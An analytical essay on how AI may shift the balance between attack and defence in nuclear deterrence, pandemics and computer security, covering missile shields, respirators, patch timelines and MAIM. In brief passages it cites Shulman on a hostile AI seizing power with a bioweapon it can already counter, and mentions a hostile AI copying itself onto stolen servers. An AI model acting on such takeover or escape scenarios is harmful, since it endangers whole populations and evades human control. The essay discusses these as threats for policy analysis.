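A truck that drives at 30 kilometres an hour for the 20 minutes between satellite passes could be anywhere in about 314 square kilometres, or a smaller area if it has to stay on roads. Both sides have simple ways to change the area the attacker must search or bombard. The defender can quadruple it by doubling the truck's speed, and the attacker can cut it to a quarter by halving the time between passes.

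AI also needs examples to learn from. According to a summary in War on the Rocks, Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson point out that there are few images of missile launchers compared with images of the commercial trucks a program could mistake for them. Winter-Levy is less worried about data, because China displays its launchers in parades. But a program trained on parade photographs might do badly at spotting a launcher under netting. Thomas MacDonald's doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, found that cheap or existing countermeasures could defeat tracking by radar satellites.

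The rival gets these advantages only if its trucks are on the road. Pimpale stresses that in peacetime Russia and China normally keep their launchers in garrisons and most of their submarines in port, all at known positions. A surprise attack would then have to find only the few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from the attacker's submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while he estimates that leaders need more than 15 to assess a warning and order a response. The rival could respond by keeping more submarines and trucks on patrol at all times, which would cost far less than a missile shield but cause more accidents and wear on the equipment.

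### Command systems and automatic retaliation

An attacker might block the order to fire nuclear weapons rather than destroy the weapons themselves. The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, radio stations and airborne command posts. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who spoke to 80,000 Hours alongside Winter-Levy, said that some states' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. AI can do little against a deep bunker whose location is already known. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, but also the most uncertain.

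A cyberattack would probably require long, continuous access to the enemy's network beforehand. If the enemy discovered the intrusion, it might think a nuclear attack was coming. The attacker could also test its malware only on a copy of the network built from incomplete knowledge. Fearon adds that the effects would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons while communications were down. He expects states to disconnect nuclear systems from other networks more thoroughly and to use printed tables of random codes.

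Goldstein and Salib think that simplicity also protects nuclear arsenals. The first bombs contained no computing equipment, missiles can work with 1950s technology, and nobody can directly hack a weapon that is not on a network. This argument is sound for warheads but, as they acknowledge, weaker for the systems that carry launch orders. If defence can dominate in computer security, formal verification could protect those systems too, which would make a disarming strike harder.

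States can also arrange for retaliation without a living leader. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if it detected signs that the leadership was dead. Goldstein and Salib describe a version that would fire unless someone regularly sent it a coded message to stop. AI could process more evidence before such a system fired, but it could also be wrong for reasons nobody understood in time.

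Automatic retaliation makes killing the leadership less useful to an attacker, but it does not protect missiles from being destroyed before launch or intercepted in flight. It would also make an accidental war more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automatic retaliation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Horowitz (2026) similarly expects states to integrate AI in more dangerous ways when they are less confident in their second-strike capability. The News reports that observers believe nuclear forces currently use AI only for support functions such as maintenance and monitoring.

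### Uncertainty as a deterrent

A government planning a first strike can test a radar, an interceptor or a submarine-hunting drone, but it cannot rehearse the whole attack against the real enemy. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the chance of success, since the attack would depend on thousands of uncertain steps.

A small error in the attacker's estimate of how reliable each step is could greatly change the estimated chance of success. If an attack has 1,000 steps that must all succeed, and each is 99.99 per cent reliable, the attack succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. If each step is 99.9 per cent reliable, that falls to 37 per cent. A real plan would have backups for many of the steps, but the attacker would have to know which failures they covered. The rival could also add decoys or change its patrols the week before the attack, so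 even an accurate estimate would not stay accurate for long.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that combining sensor data well enough for a perfect first strike may be computationally intractable, meaning that no realistic computer could do it. He also thinks AI could help the rival deceive the attacker. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go as far as Geist on the first point. Deterrence does not require the problem to be intractable, because it is enough for the attacker to doubt that the system works. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon, and then risk the country on it.

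How much doubt about a first strike's success is enough to deter it depends on what the attacker is willing to lose. The usual academic view is that destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal achieves very little, since the rest would still devastate the attacker. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A ruler who cares little about civilian deaths might accept odds that an elected government would refuse. A government that fears an attack within hours may also prefer a first strike that might fail to waiting.

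### The dispute over speed

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive if states have time to respond to one another's advances, as they have for 80 years. An attacker would need to be almost certain of destroying its rival's nuclear forces, and the rival can often create enough doubt with netting, decoys or faster trucks. Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry about "windows of vulnerability", periods when AI gives one side an advantage before the other has adapted. A missile shield or an ocean full of sensors would take years to build, and the rival could see it being built. The rival might not notice better software for analysing existing intelligence.

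Pimpale thinks a large enough AI lead could be decisive. He argues that hunting submarines and intercepting missiles have always been possible but too expensive, and that AI could make them much cheaper for one side only. In his longer essay, he estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead could gain the ability to disarm its rival in two to five years. He accepts that the rival could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but expects the attacker to counter them faster. Large additions to the rival's forces would probably come too late. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031.

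Pimpale's timetable would be a serious problem for a state that could respond only by building a new submarine, but it is less threatening to one that can disperse its existing missile trucks within a week. His estimate also assumes that the attacker solves several hard problems at the same time, and recent research on submarines gives good reason to doubt that it would solve the problem of finding them within five years.

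*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between these two. It considers a first strike unlikely to succeed on its own, but predicts that nuclear weapons will protect a state only for a while. A state can keep its deterrent up to date if it uses that time to develop AI. Otherwise, it will fall further behind. Even without attacking, the leading state could then demand one small concession after another, each too minor to justify nuclear war, or outgrow its rival until the rival collapsed politically, as the Soviet Union did.

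Fearon doubts that wealth can be turned into power over a nuclear state in this way. He compares conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, and the side that cares more may win. Winter-Levy says the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet have little ability to coerce it on matters it considers vital. Nuclear weapons protect a state this way only on vital matters, however. Goldstein and Salib expect that a state far ahead in AI could win wars in third countries even if every nuclear arsenal remained intact.

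### Peers, large arsenals and small ones

China would be the hardest country for an American shield to stop, and the United States would be at least as hard for a Chinese one. Each could use its own AI to improve its missiles, decoys and command systems. Pimpale put the American lead in AI at about seven months in 2026, and thought it could easily reverse. If industry doubled every year, a seven-month lead would multiply the ratio of American to Chinese industry by about 1.5. If industry doubled every month, the same lead would multiply it by 128. Only the second advantage looks large enough to overcome China's countermeasures, and it depends on the most extreme growth forecast. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China.

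Russia has a much larger and more varied arsenal but no significant AI industry. Pimpale expects its armed forces to rely on freely available models several years behind the best ones. That may be too pessimistic about software, since British government tests found the best open-weight models only four to seven months behind the leading models in cyberattack. Russia would still lack the advanced chips and automated factories to match a rival's production. In the near term, it has 1,700 deployed warheads, so it could lose many and still retaliate. Over decades, it might depend on China for AI, or on Poseidon and other weapons that do not have to pass through a missile shield.

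The smallest arsenals are the most exposed. A shield that could engage a few dozen missiles would be nearly useless against Russia but might stop most of what North Korea could launch at the United States, even if the United States had not struck first. Britain has more capable weapons but keeps them all on submarines, so a single breakthrough in detection could threaten its whole deterrent. Britain's alliances offer some protection, because an attacker might have to disarm the United States and France at the same time. North Korea has defence treaties with two nuclear powers, China and Russia. It can also threaten closer targets such as Seoul, which is within range of its conventional missiles and which a shield over American cities would not protect.

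## Whether the defences would be in place before the attacks

Even a defence that would win in the long run can't stop an attack that comes before it is built. Shulman expects defenders to win against bioweapons eventually, but he told 80,000 Hours that such weapons might be very effective for a period before defences expanded. The danger depends on how long that period lasts and on the risk in each year. If the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in seven years is 30 per cent. Halving the period would cut that to 16 per cent, even if the long-run balance between attack and defence stayed the same.

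### Why attacks might come first

Shulman gave the reason to Patel in 2023, while describing how AI systems might seize power. If skilled thinking suddenly becomes abundant, it first benefits activities that do not depend on large stocks of equipment. He gave the example of computers, where better software speeds up every chip already in use but a better chip design improves only the chips made afterwards. He named cyberattacks and pathogen design as early uses of abundant thinking. North Korea already steals money through cyberattacks, with abilities he called "puny" beside those of the United States or China. A pathogen multiplies in the people it infects, so an attacker does not need a large factory.

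Most physical defences do badly in this comparison because they have to be built and deployed as well as designed. Respirators have to be manufactured and worn, air filters have to be fitted, and interceptors need test flights and rockets to carry them. AI-enabled industry might do all this quickly, but there could be a period when AI was already doing abundant intellectual work but robots were still scarce.

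An attacker also knows in advance which organism to prepare for. Shulman told Patel that a hostile AI could develop the countermeasure to its own bioweapon before releasing it, then spare the people who surrendered. Defenders who relied on a vaccine would start developing it only after the release. Defences that don't depend on identifying the pathogen, such as respirators, would weaken this threat, but only if people already had them.

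Nuclear missiles already exist, so a shield against them can only come later. Shulman expects AI to improve the search for submarines and missile trucks before newly built weapons add to that advantage. A state might therefore be able to find most of its rival's nuclear weapons years before it had enough interceptors to stop the ones it missed.

### Defences that also consist mainly of thinking

Shulman's argument favours any activity that needs little equipment, including some defences. Attackers and defenders need the same skill to find a flaw in a program, and a company can copy a fix to millions of machines for almost nothing.

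| Task | What cheap thinking speeds up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a computer | Finding a flaw and writing the attack | Very little, if the machine is online |
| Securing a computer | Finding the flaw and writing the repair | Testing and installing the repair |
| Making a pathogen | Design, and advice when experiments fail | Getting materials and doing the laboratory work |
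| Making a vaccine | Design | Trials, manufacture and injections |
| Supplying respirators | Design | Manufacture, delivery and fitting |

In computing, the attacker's advantage comes mostly from the time defenders take to install security patches. The argument that attacks will come before defences is therefore weak for a browser that updates itself but strong for old industrial equipment.

Attacks are less certain to come before defences with pathogens than with cyberattacks, because making an organism takes physical work. In a 2025 trial, few novices finished the laboratory tasks, with or without AI. This difficulty gives defenders some extra time, but they would have less if automated laboratories became common.

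Governments can waste the time they have. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, America's public health agency stopped others from testing for the virus while its own test was faulty and late. He also thought it would have been worth spending at least ten times more on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for vaccines before trials had shown they worked. He hopes trusted AI advisers would point out such mistakes as they happened and protect politicians from blame for sensible gambles that failed. This would speed up physical defences without any new factories, but only in countries whose leaders took the advice.

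### Differential technological development

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development*, suggest that Bostrom's principle of putting protective inventions before dangerous ones could guide government research funding and regulation, as well as spending by philanthropists and companies. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter based partly on their work, describes three types of technology worth speeding up:

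- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, as code locks did for nuclear weapons.
- Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing the source of the danger.
- Substitutes do the same job with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

One reason to speed up work on defences is that bans on dangerous technology often fail. Sandberg finds that bans can work when the technology needs large and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one authority makes the decisions. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor. A treaty can limit missile silos because they are easy to see, but hacking tools are harder to limit because they are cheap and easy to hide.

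Speeding up a defence also requires less agreement than stopping a weapon, because a single funder can pay for a defence that all the others have overlooked, whereas a ban can fail if one reckless laboratory breaks it.

Encryption is the clearest current example. A powerful enough quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption now in use, so cryptographers are preparing replacements before anyone has built one. They can do this because they know what the threat is and the replacements counter it directly.

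The effects of an invention are often much harder to predict. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military use for it. American engineers then used it to develop a stealth bomber. Sandberg accepts that such predictions are often unreliable, but thinks they are easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, or when a defence acts directly on the problem. Respirators meet this last condition well, unlike an AI model, which can find flaws for either an attacker or a defender.

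Slowing AI could delay defences as well as attacks. Suppose defenders need four years of research at today's speed after the first dangerous pathogen design, then one year to make and distribute equipment. If AI made the research four times as fast, the wait would shrink from five years to two. But if AI also made the yearly risk four times as high, those two years would be about as dangerous as eight years at the old rate, which is worse than the original five. Whether slowing down helps therefore depends on whether AI raises the yearly risk by a larger factor than it shortens the wait for protection.

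Sandberg also concedes that the approach fails in zero-sum rivalries, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Two rivals may both welcome better respirators, but neither will want the other to get a missile shield first.

### Defensive acceleration

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, adds the condition that the defences people speed up should not give central authorities more power, so that protection does not depend on good people, or good AI systems, being in charge. He supports clean indoor air, vaccines that anyone can inspect and make, and secure software. He also argues that free societies do best where defence is easy, because constant danger gives someone the chance to take permanent power as a protector.

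He illustrates this with an imagined outbreak in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, and people carry devices that detect the virus. About 60 per cent of people put on masks when a device beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak is over in two months. If those people neither caught nor spread the virus, and the other 40 per cent took no precautions, the outbreak would shrink only if filtered air had already cut spread to fewer than 2.5 new infections per case. The story therefore relies heavily on equipment installed before the virus appeared.

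Buterin says the most compelling criticism came from people who work on AI safety. They argue that AI might match human abilities within three years and become superintelligent three years after that, which would leave far too little time to build the defences. On this view, governments must also slow down the dangerous technology.

He prefers legal liability for the harm that AI systems cause as a response. He suggests extending it to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, which would give a power company a financial reason to secure its computers before an attack. But he thinks armed forces are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI, and acknowledges that liability would not restrain them.

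Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years if he became convinced that liability was not enough. Industrial AI chips would need signed permission each week from all of three international bodies to keep working, and the bodies could only permit every chip or none. The cut would give factories time to make respirators and filters, but it would also shut down most of the AI systems that defenders use to repair software, so it suits physical defences better than digital ones.

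The Course Correct raises a different objection, that people worried about catastrophe have neglected the institutions that investigate threats and maintain alliances. It calls the belief that safety is mainly a matter of inventing defences faster "naive defensive acceleration", though it still considers some defensive work very promising, especially in biology. The objection is strongest where a defence exists but few people have it, as with elastomeric respirators.

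### Early access and slower release in 2026

AI companies have begun to apply these ideas by giving defenders a new model before anyone else. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders both do this for cybersecurity. The approach suits software because a company can fix the flaws a model finds without building anything physical. It is less decentralised than Buterin would like, because an AI company decides who counts as a defender.

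OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense initiative is meant to "advance defensive acceleration in biology", according to The Course Correct. 80,000 Hours reports that Entrepreneur First, a start-up incubator, has launched a programme inspired by Buterin's ideas. Better models and more start-ups could help people design vaccines and sensors sooner. Early access alone will probably achieve less in biology than in software, because someone still has to run the trials and make the products.

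Companies can also release models more slowly, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public. Unlike a pause in development, a delayed release lets vetted defenders use the model in the meantime. Shulman is wary of an early voluntary pause. He told 80,000 Hours that it might use up the willingness to pause later, when AI is automating research and having two years rather than two months for safety work could make an enormous difference.

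He would also like governments to be able to slow industrial growth at that stage, for instance so that the economy doubled every year instead of every month. A decade's worth of technological progress might then take six months or a year rather than one month. The great powers would have to agree to this, because each would otherwise fear that its rivals had not slowed down.

### How long a head start lasts

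The head start from early access ends when attackers get an equally capable model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones overall. AISI's July 2026 report put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Attackers could catch up sooner by stealing a closed model or getting round its safeguards.

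Even the longer head start was too short for open-source maintainers to fix most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. By early November 2026, about seven months after the company announced Mythos Preview, they had fixed about one in eight.

### A timeline for patches and respirators

Suppose that defenders find a flaw 30 days into the head start and the maintainers release a fix two weeks later, on day 44. Suppose also that owners install it on half of the remaining machines every 55 days. That matches Verizon's figure for the first half of machines, though the rest may well take longer. If the head start lasts H days, the share of machines still exposed when it ends is

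2<sup>−(H − 44)/55</sup>.

Suppose factories start by making 1 million respirators a month and double their output every three months. The United States needs about 30 million for its key workers and 340 million for everyone.

| Position at the end of the head start | Four months | Seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Machines exposed, fix released on day 44 | 38% | 12% |
| Machines exposed, fix delayed by 90 days | 100% | 38% |
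| Machines exposed, no delay, half of the rest fixed every 10 days | 0.5% | 0.001% |
| Key workers with respirators | 17% | 43% |
| All Americans with respirators | 1.5% | 4% |

At the 55-day pace, it would take about a year after the fix's release to cover 99 per cent of machines. At the ten-day pace it would take 66 days, which is within even the shorter head start. Faster installation would therefore help more than a few extra months of early access, but it would not help machines whose makers no longer supply fixes. If a water company needed three years to replace its old controllers, a head start of four to seven months would be less than a fifth of the time it needed.

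The factories would have made enough respirators for key workers after just over ten months, and enough for everyone during the 21st month. The head start would end before either date, but a biological attacker would still have to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. If that took another year, the attack would come 16 to 19 months after the head start began. All key workers could have respirators by then, but there would be only 125 to 253 million for the whole population.

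Governments can order respirators before a dangerous model appears, because the same equipment works against many organisms. In this example, an order placed a year earlier would supply everyone by about the ninth month of the head start, well before the attack. It would also reassure manufacturers, who might otherwise expand as cautiously as chipmakers do. Software owners cannot fix a flaw before anyone finds it, but they can move programs to memory-safe languages and isolate their oldest machines before the next model appears.

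## Whether strong defences would add up to a safer world

Defences that arrive in time and work as intended could still make the world more dangerous, because other states would react to them. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in the 1960s when deciding whether to deploy missile defences.

### Why two rivals agreed to stay exposed

In late 1966 the Soviet Union was installing interceptors around Moscow, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a system that included local defences for 25 cities. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, advised against trying to protect cities from a heavy Soviet attack. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he argued that the Soviet Union would have to enlarge its missile force in response, which would leave Americans no safer.

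The Soviet Union would have to respond because a shield reduces the number of deaths its owner would suffer after attacking first. American officials estimated that if the United States built a $10 billion shield and the Soviet Union did not respond, a war started by the United States would kill 70 million Soviet citizens but only 15 million Americans. The Soviet government could not rely on American good intentions for its survival, so it would need enough new weapons to raise the American death toll to about 80 million.

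The United States was already behaving as McNamara expected the Soviet Union to. According to McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), it kept more than 2,200 nuclear weapons on alert, and 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. A Soviet shield would have had to stop more than 80 per cent of the alert weapons to let fewer than 400 through. Even so, the United States had spent $1.2 billion in five or six years on devices to help its missiles get through, and it planned new missiles with three warheads each.

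In June 1967 McNamara explained the problem to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, whom the National Security Archive (2021) describes as bemused. Five years later the two governments signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*. Each promised not to defend its whole territory, but could protect its capital and one missile field with up to 100 interceptors at each site. A later protocol cut this to a single site. The exception for missile fields fits McNamara's reasoning, because guarding missiles helps a state to retaliate, while guarding cities weakens its rival's ability to do so. The treaty also banned interceptors in space and the transfer of anti-missile systems to other countries.

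The preamble said that limits on missile defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons. Both sides still went on adding warheads for years, but neither had to add even more to overcome a national missile defence. McNamara had opposed only some kinds of missile defence. He thought that a $4 billion system might prevent all American deaths from a Chinese attack with up to 25 missiles, and would protect the country well against accidental launches.

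### Leaky shields on both sides

In the 1986 debate *Star Wars*, the analyst John Pike said that when both sides have leaky defences, whichever strikes first can greatly limit the other's retaliation. Another speaker, Lionel Abel, could not see why equal defences would give either side an advantage.

A missile defence too small to stop a full attack can still stop the warheads an enemy has left after a first strike. If two countries each have 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 200, whichever first destroys 800 of the other's warheads can stop the remaining 200. Even equal defences help most when their owner attacks first, and each government knows this is true of the other.

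The physicist George Chapline replied that he knew of no rigorous argument about what happens when only one side has a leaky shield. Pike's argument depends on the first strike working. If 800 warheads survived it, 600 would get through the shield, and attacking first would still be suicidal. Shields are therefore most destabilising when missiles are easy to find, and AI might make missiles easier to find.

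### Proposals to build shields together

If both sides could protect themselves, defence might replace deterrence. President Reagan hoped for this in the 1980s when he launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a national missile shield. In his guidance of June 1986, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, he accepted that Soviet leaders "genuinely believe that we seek a first-strike advantage". He proposed that each side invite the other to watch its tests. Neither would deploy a shield until both had agreed to reduce their ballistic missiles, and each would then share its working system with the other.

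It makes sense to reduce the missiles first. A shield that can stop 100 warheads does little against 1,000. But if both sides have agreed to destroy their missiles and one has secretly kept 50, the shield can stop them all. Reagan made a similar case to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at their summit in Reykjavik that October. According to the American *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he said defences would protect both countries against cheating and against third countries' missiles.

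At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to eliminate all their ballistic missiles within ten years. They failed largely because Gorbachev wanted to confine work on space defences to laboratories for that period, and Reagan refused. In the U.S. Department of State's *Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session* (1986), Reagan asks why anyone would object to a defence against weapons that no longer existed, and offers to share it with the Soviet side. Gorbachev was more concerned about the years before the missiles were gone, when one side might keep weapons "under the guise of defensive weapons". He also rejected Reagan's offer, saying "I don't believe you're going to share it", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan’s Parting Shot*.

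Gorbachev had good reason to doubt Reagan's promise to share missile defences. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited such transfers, so the two sides would have had to change it, and a later president could have broken the promise. Sharing a defence also shows a rival how to defeat it. The History News Network's *Previously Secret U.S. and Soviet Documents on the 1986 Reagan-Gorbachev Summit* reports that the agreement would have needed "an exceptional level of trust" that neither side had developed.

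### The danger during construction

A partly built missile defence gives a rival both a reason to act soon and an easy target. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, set three conditions for deploying such defences (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). They had to work, they had to survive an attack, and an extra unit of defence had to cost less than the extra offence needed to overcome it. He said in remarks reported by Time that vulnerable defences would be "tempting targets". At today's prices, interceptors cost far more than the offence needed to overcome them, and a constellation in orbit is least likely to survive an attack while it is incomplete.

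Suppose there is a chance p that the shield's owner would use its advantage once the shield was finished. If L is the rival's loss in that case and C is the cost to the rival of acting now, it gains by acting now if

p × L > C.

If acting now means nuclear war, the harm to the rival from acting (C) is about as large as the harm it would suffer if the worst happened (L), so it should wait unless it is almost certain of the worst. But if it can disable satellites or factories without starting a war, C might be only a tenth of L, and acting is worthwhile if the probability of the worst (p) is above 10 per cent. Pre-emption is therefore more likely to begin with sabotage than with a nuclear strike, though the sabotage could lead to one. The builder may also be tempted to act early if it expects its rival to catch up.

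People have considered preventive attacks before. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes to prevent the rise of the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, so fear of a rival's future strength does not always lead to war. But the Soviet and Chinese arsenals took years to grow, and AI-enabled industry might give governments much less time to find an alternative to attacking.

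### Deterring a bid for AI dominance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone had it might gain a "strategic monopoly", perhaps by building a missile shield that left rivals unable to retaliate. Rivals could threaten to sabotage the project before it got that far. Since each great power could do this to the others, none could expect to win the race. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

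The threats would escalate gradually. Spies would watch a rival's project, and saboteurs might then quietly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, hackers could openly disable a data centre or its power supply, and missile strikes would come later if needed. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the 1972 treaty left cities undefended. They also suggest that AI could inspect a rival's data centre and, to protect its secrets, report only whether the rival was keeping its commitments.

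Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collects objections to the proposal in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. One of the most serious is that there is no clear red line. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but a state could enlarge an AI project in steps too small to provoke an attack. Delaney also gives the reply that uncertainty can deter. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, yet it is more cautious than it would be if NATO never responded. Small acts of sabotage could also show where a state's limits lie before anyone fires a missile.

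Delaney thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it would attack American AI projects seriously enough to delay them by six months. If it did attack, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how a conclusion can be unlikely even when each step towards it is plausible.

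The proposal also conflicts with strong cyber and missile defences. If nobody could break into a data centre's software, rivals would have to rely on insiders and physical attacks, and a good missile shield would stop many of their missiles. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might therefore want AI companies to avoid the highest level of cybersecurity. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to keep their models away from terrorists. Meeting both aims would require security that stops a criminal group but not a great power, which would be harder to maintain as criminals gained better AI.

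### When protection helps the attacker

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend spreading technologies that favour defence and restricting those that favour catastrophic attacks. This is a reasonable general rule, but a purely defensive technology can still increase the danger. In an example from The Course Correct, Countryland builds impenetrable border walls to keep out invaders. Its neighbour Stateground has a secret stock of contagious biological weapons, which it has never used because the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls now keep the disease inside Countryland, so Stateground can attack more safely.

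The essay suggests that Countryland could avoid the problem by forming an alliance with Stateground or by spending the money on biological defences instead. It adds that the problem may not arise if many people still cross the border.

A simple model shows why the type of protection matters. Let s be the chance that a release starts an epidemic in Countryland, and r the chance that the epidemic then returns to Stateground. If Stateground values the damage to Countryland at G, would lose B from an epidemic at home, and pays c for the attack (including the risk of punishment), it gains by attacking if

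s × (G − rB) > c.

The table uses invented values, with G at 10 and c at 1.

| Protection | s | r | B | s × (G − rB) | Does an attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 100 | −40 | No |
| Walls only | 1 | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | Yes |
| Respirators in Stateground only | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Respirators in both countries | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.75 | No |
| Walls, and respirators in Countryland | 0.1 | 0.05 | 100 | 0.5 | No |

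Respirators are dangerous when only the attacker has them, because the attacker then has less reason to fear infecting its own people. That is a reason to distribute them widely rather than keep them secret. Fear of infecting their own people doesn't restrain Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", those who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, so respirators help protect against them whoever else has them. Giving missile shields to every nuclear power, however, would weaken everyone's deterrent and could reward whoever struck first.

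### How failure in one field affects the others

Interceptors need software to find their targets, and laboratories need it to analyse samples and design vaccines. Both also need electricity. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how an attacker might hack digital thermostats to switch on and off every few minutes, causing power surges that burn out transformers. Replacements can take years to arrive. A long power failure would stop germicidal lamps and the fans in buildings with filtered air, though ordinary respirators would still work.

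A successful defence in one field can also push attackers towards another. If a missile shield neutralised a state's nuclear deterrent, that state might develop a pathogen as a substitute, so the shield would be more dangerous in a world without biological defences. This is a reason to distribute respirators and clean indoor air before building the shield. An epidemic could weaken the other defences by keeping the engineers who run them at home.

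Some people argue that defeat in a single field could undo every other defence. If an attacker can seize power by winning in one field, strength in the others does not help. This is true almost by definition, but it is a useful warning because layers of defence only help against attacks that have to pass through all of them. Suppose the yearly risks of catastrophe are independent, at 0.1 per cent from biological attacks, 0.1 per cent from nuclear war and 5 per cent from cyberattacks. The total is about 5.2 per cent, and eliminating the biological and nuclear risks would reduce it only to 5 per cent.

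The claim is most convincing for computers in a highly automated society. Someone who seized its software might gain control of the army, the power grid and the laboratories at once. In 2026 an intruder would still face soldiers and engineers who could disobey false orders or switch off machines. A pandemic could devastate civilisation without giving anyone control of what remained, and a state that lost its nuclear deterrent would be exposed to coercion but not yet conquered. Designers can also stop failures from spreading by giving essential systems separate software and manual controls.

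Attackers in every field have the advantage of being able to ignore the law. A hostile AI could copy itself onto stolen servers, while the operators of a defensive AI might need the owners' permission to remove it. Defenders, in turn, can call on the police and public money, but a government would need to define defenders' powers before an emergency.

### Who controls the defences

Rivals might be unable to deter a state with a reliable missile shield, secure computers and a large lead in AI. Other countries would then depend on that state's restraint. At Reykjavik, Reagan cited a precedent for such restraint. When the United States was the only nuclear power, he said, it could have dictated to the world but instead offered to put its weapons under international control. Delaney adds that even a state with a decisive advantage might lose more than it gained by overthrowing its rival.

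The American nuclear monopoly is weak evidence about a permanent advantage, because it lasted only four years. A defence that nobody could overcome might last for decades, under leaders nobody has chosen yet. Delaney doubts that a promise made beforehand could bind a state with such a defence, since other countries could no longer put pressure on it. He suggests that the United States could instruct its AI systems never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block attempts to build a system without that rule. Rivals would still have to verify that every system followed the rule, including secret military ones.

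Defences could also help a government control its own people. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might create "an unshakable totalitarian regime". Disease monitoring could add to that surveillance. Pooled sewage from a million people reveals little about any one of them, but air samplers in every home could collect the DNA of residents and visitors, and compulsory testing could show where people had been. Like Buterin, Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest AI chips that need regular permission to keep working. This would make smuggled chips less useful to terrorists, but a repressive government could use the same power to shut down its opponents' AI systems.

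Respirators, germicidal lamps and memory-safe software carry much less of this risk, because they protect people without identifying them and keep working without a central authority's permission. Sewage monitoring can be nearly as anonymous if laboratories pool samples from large areas and discard the human DNA. A missile shield needs a central command, so citizens and allies would have to rely on laws and divided authority to limit what its commanders could do.
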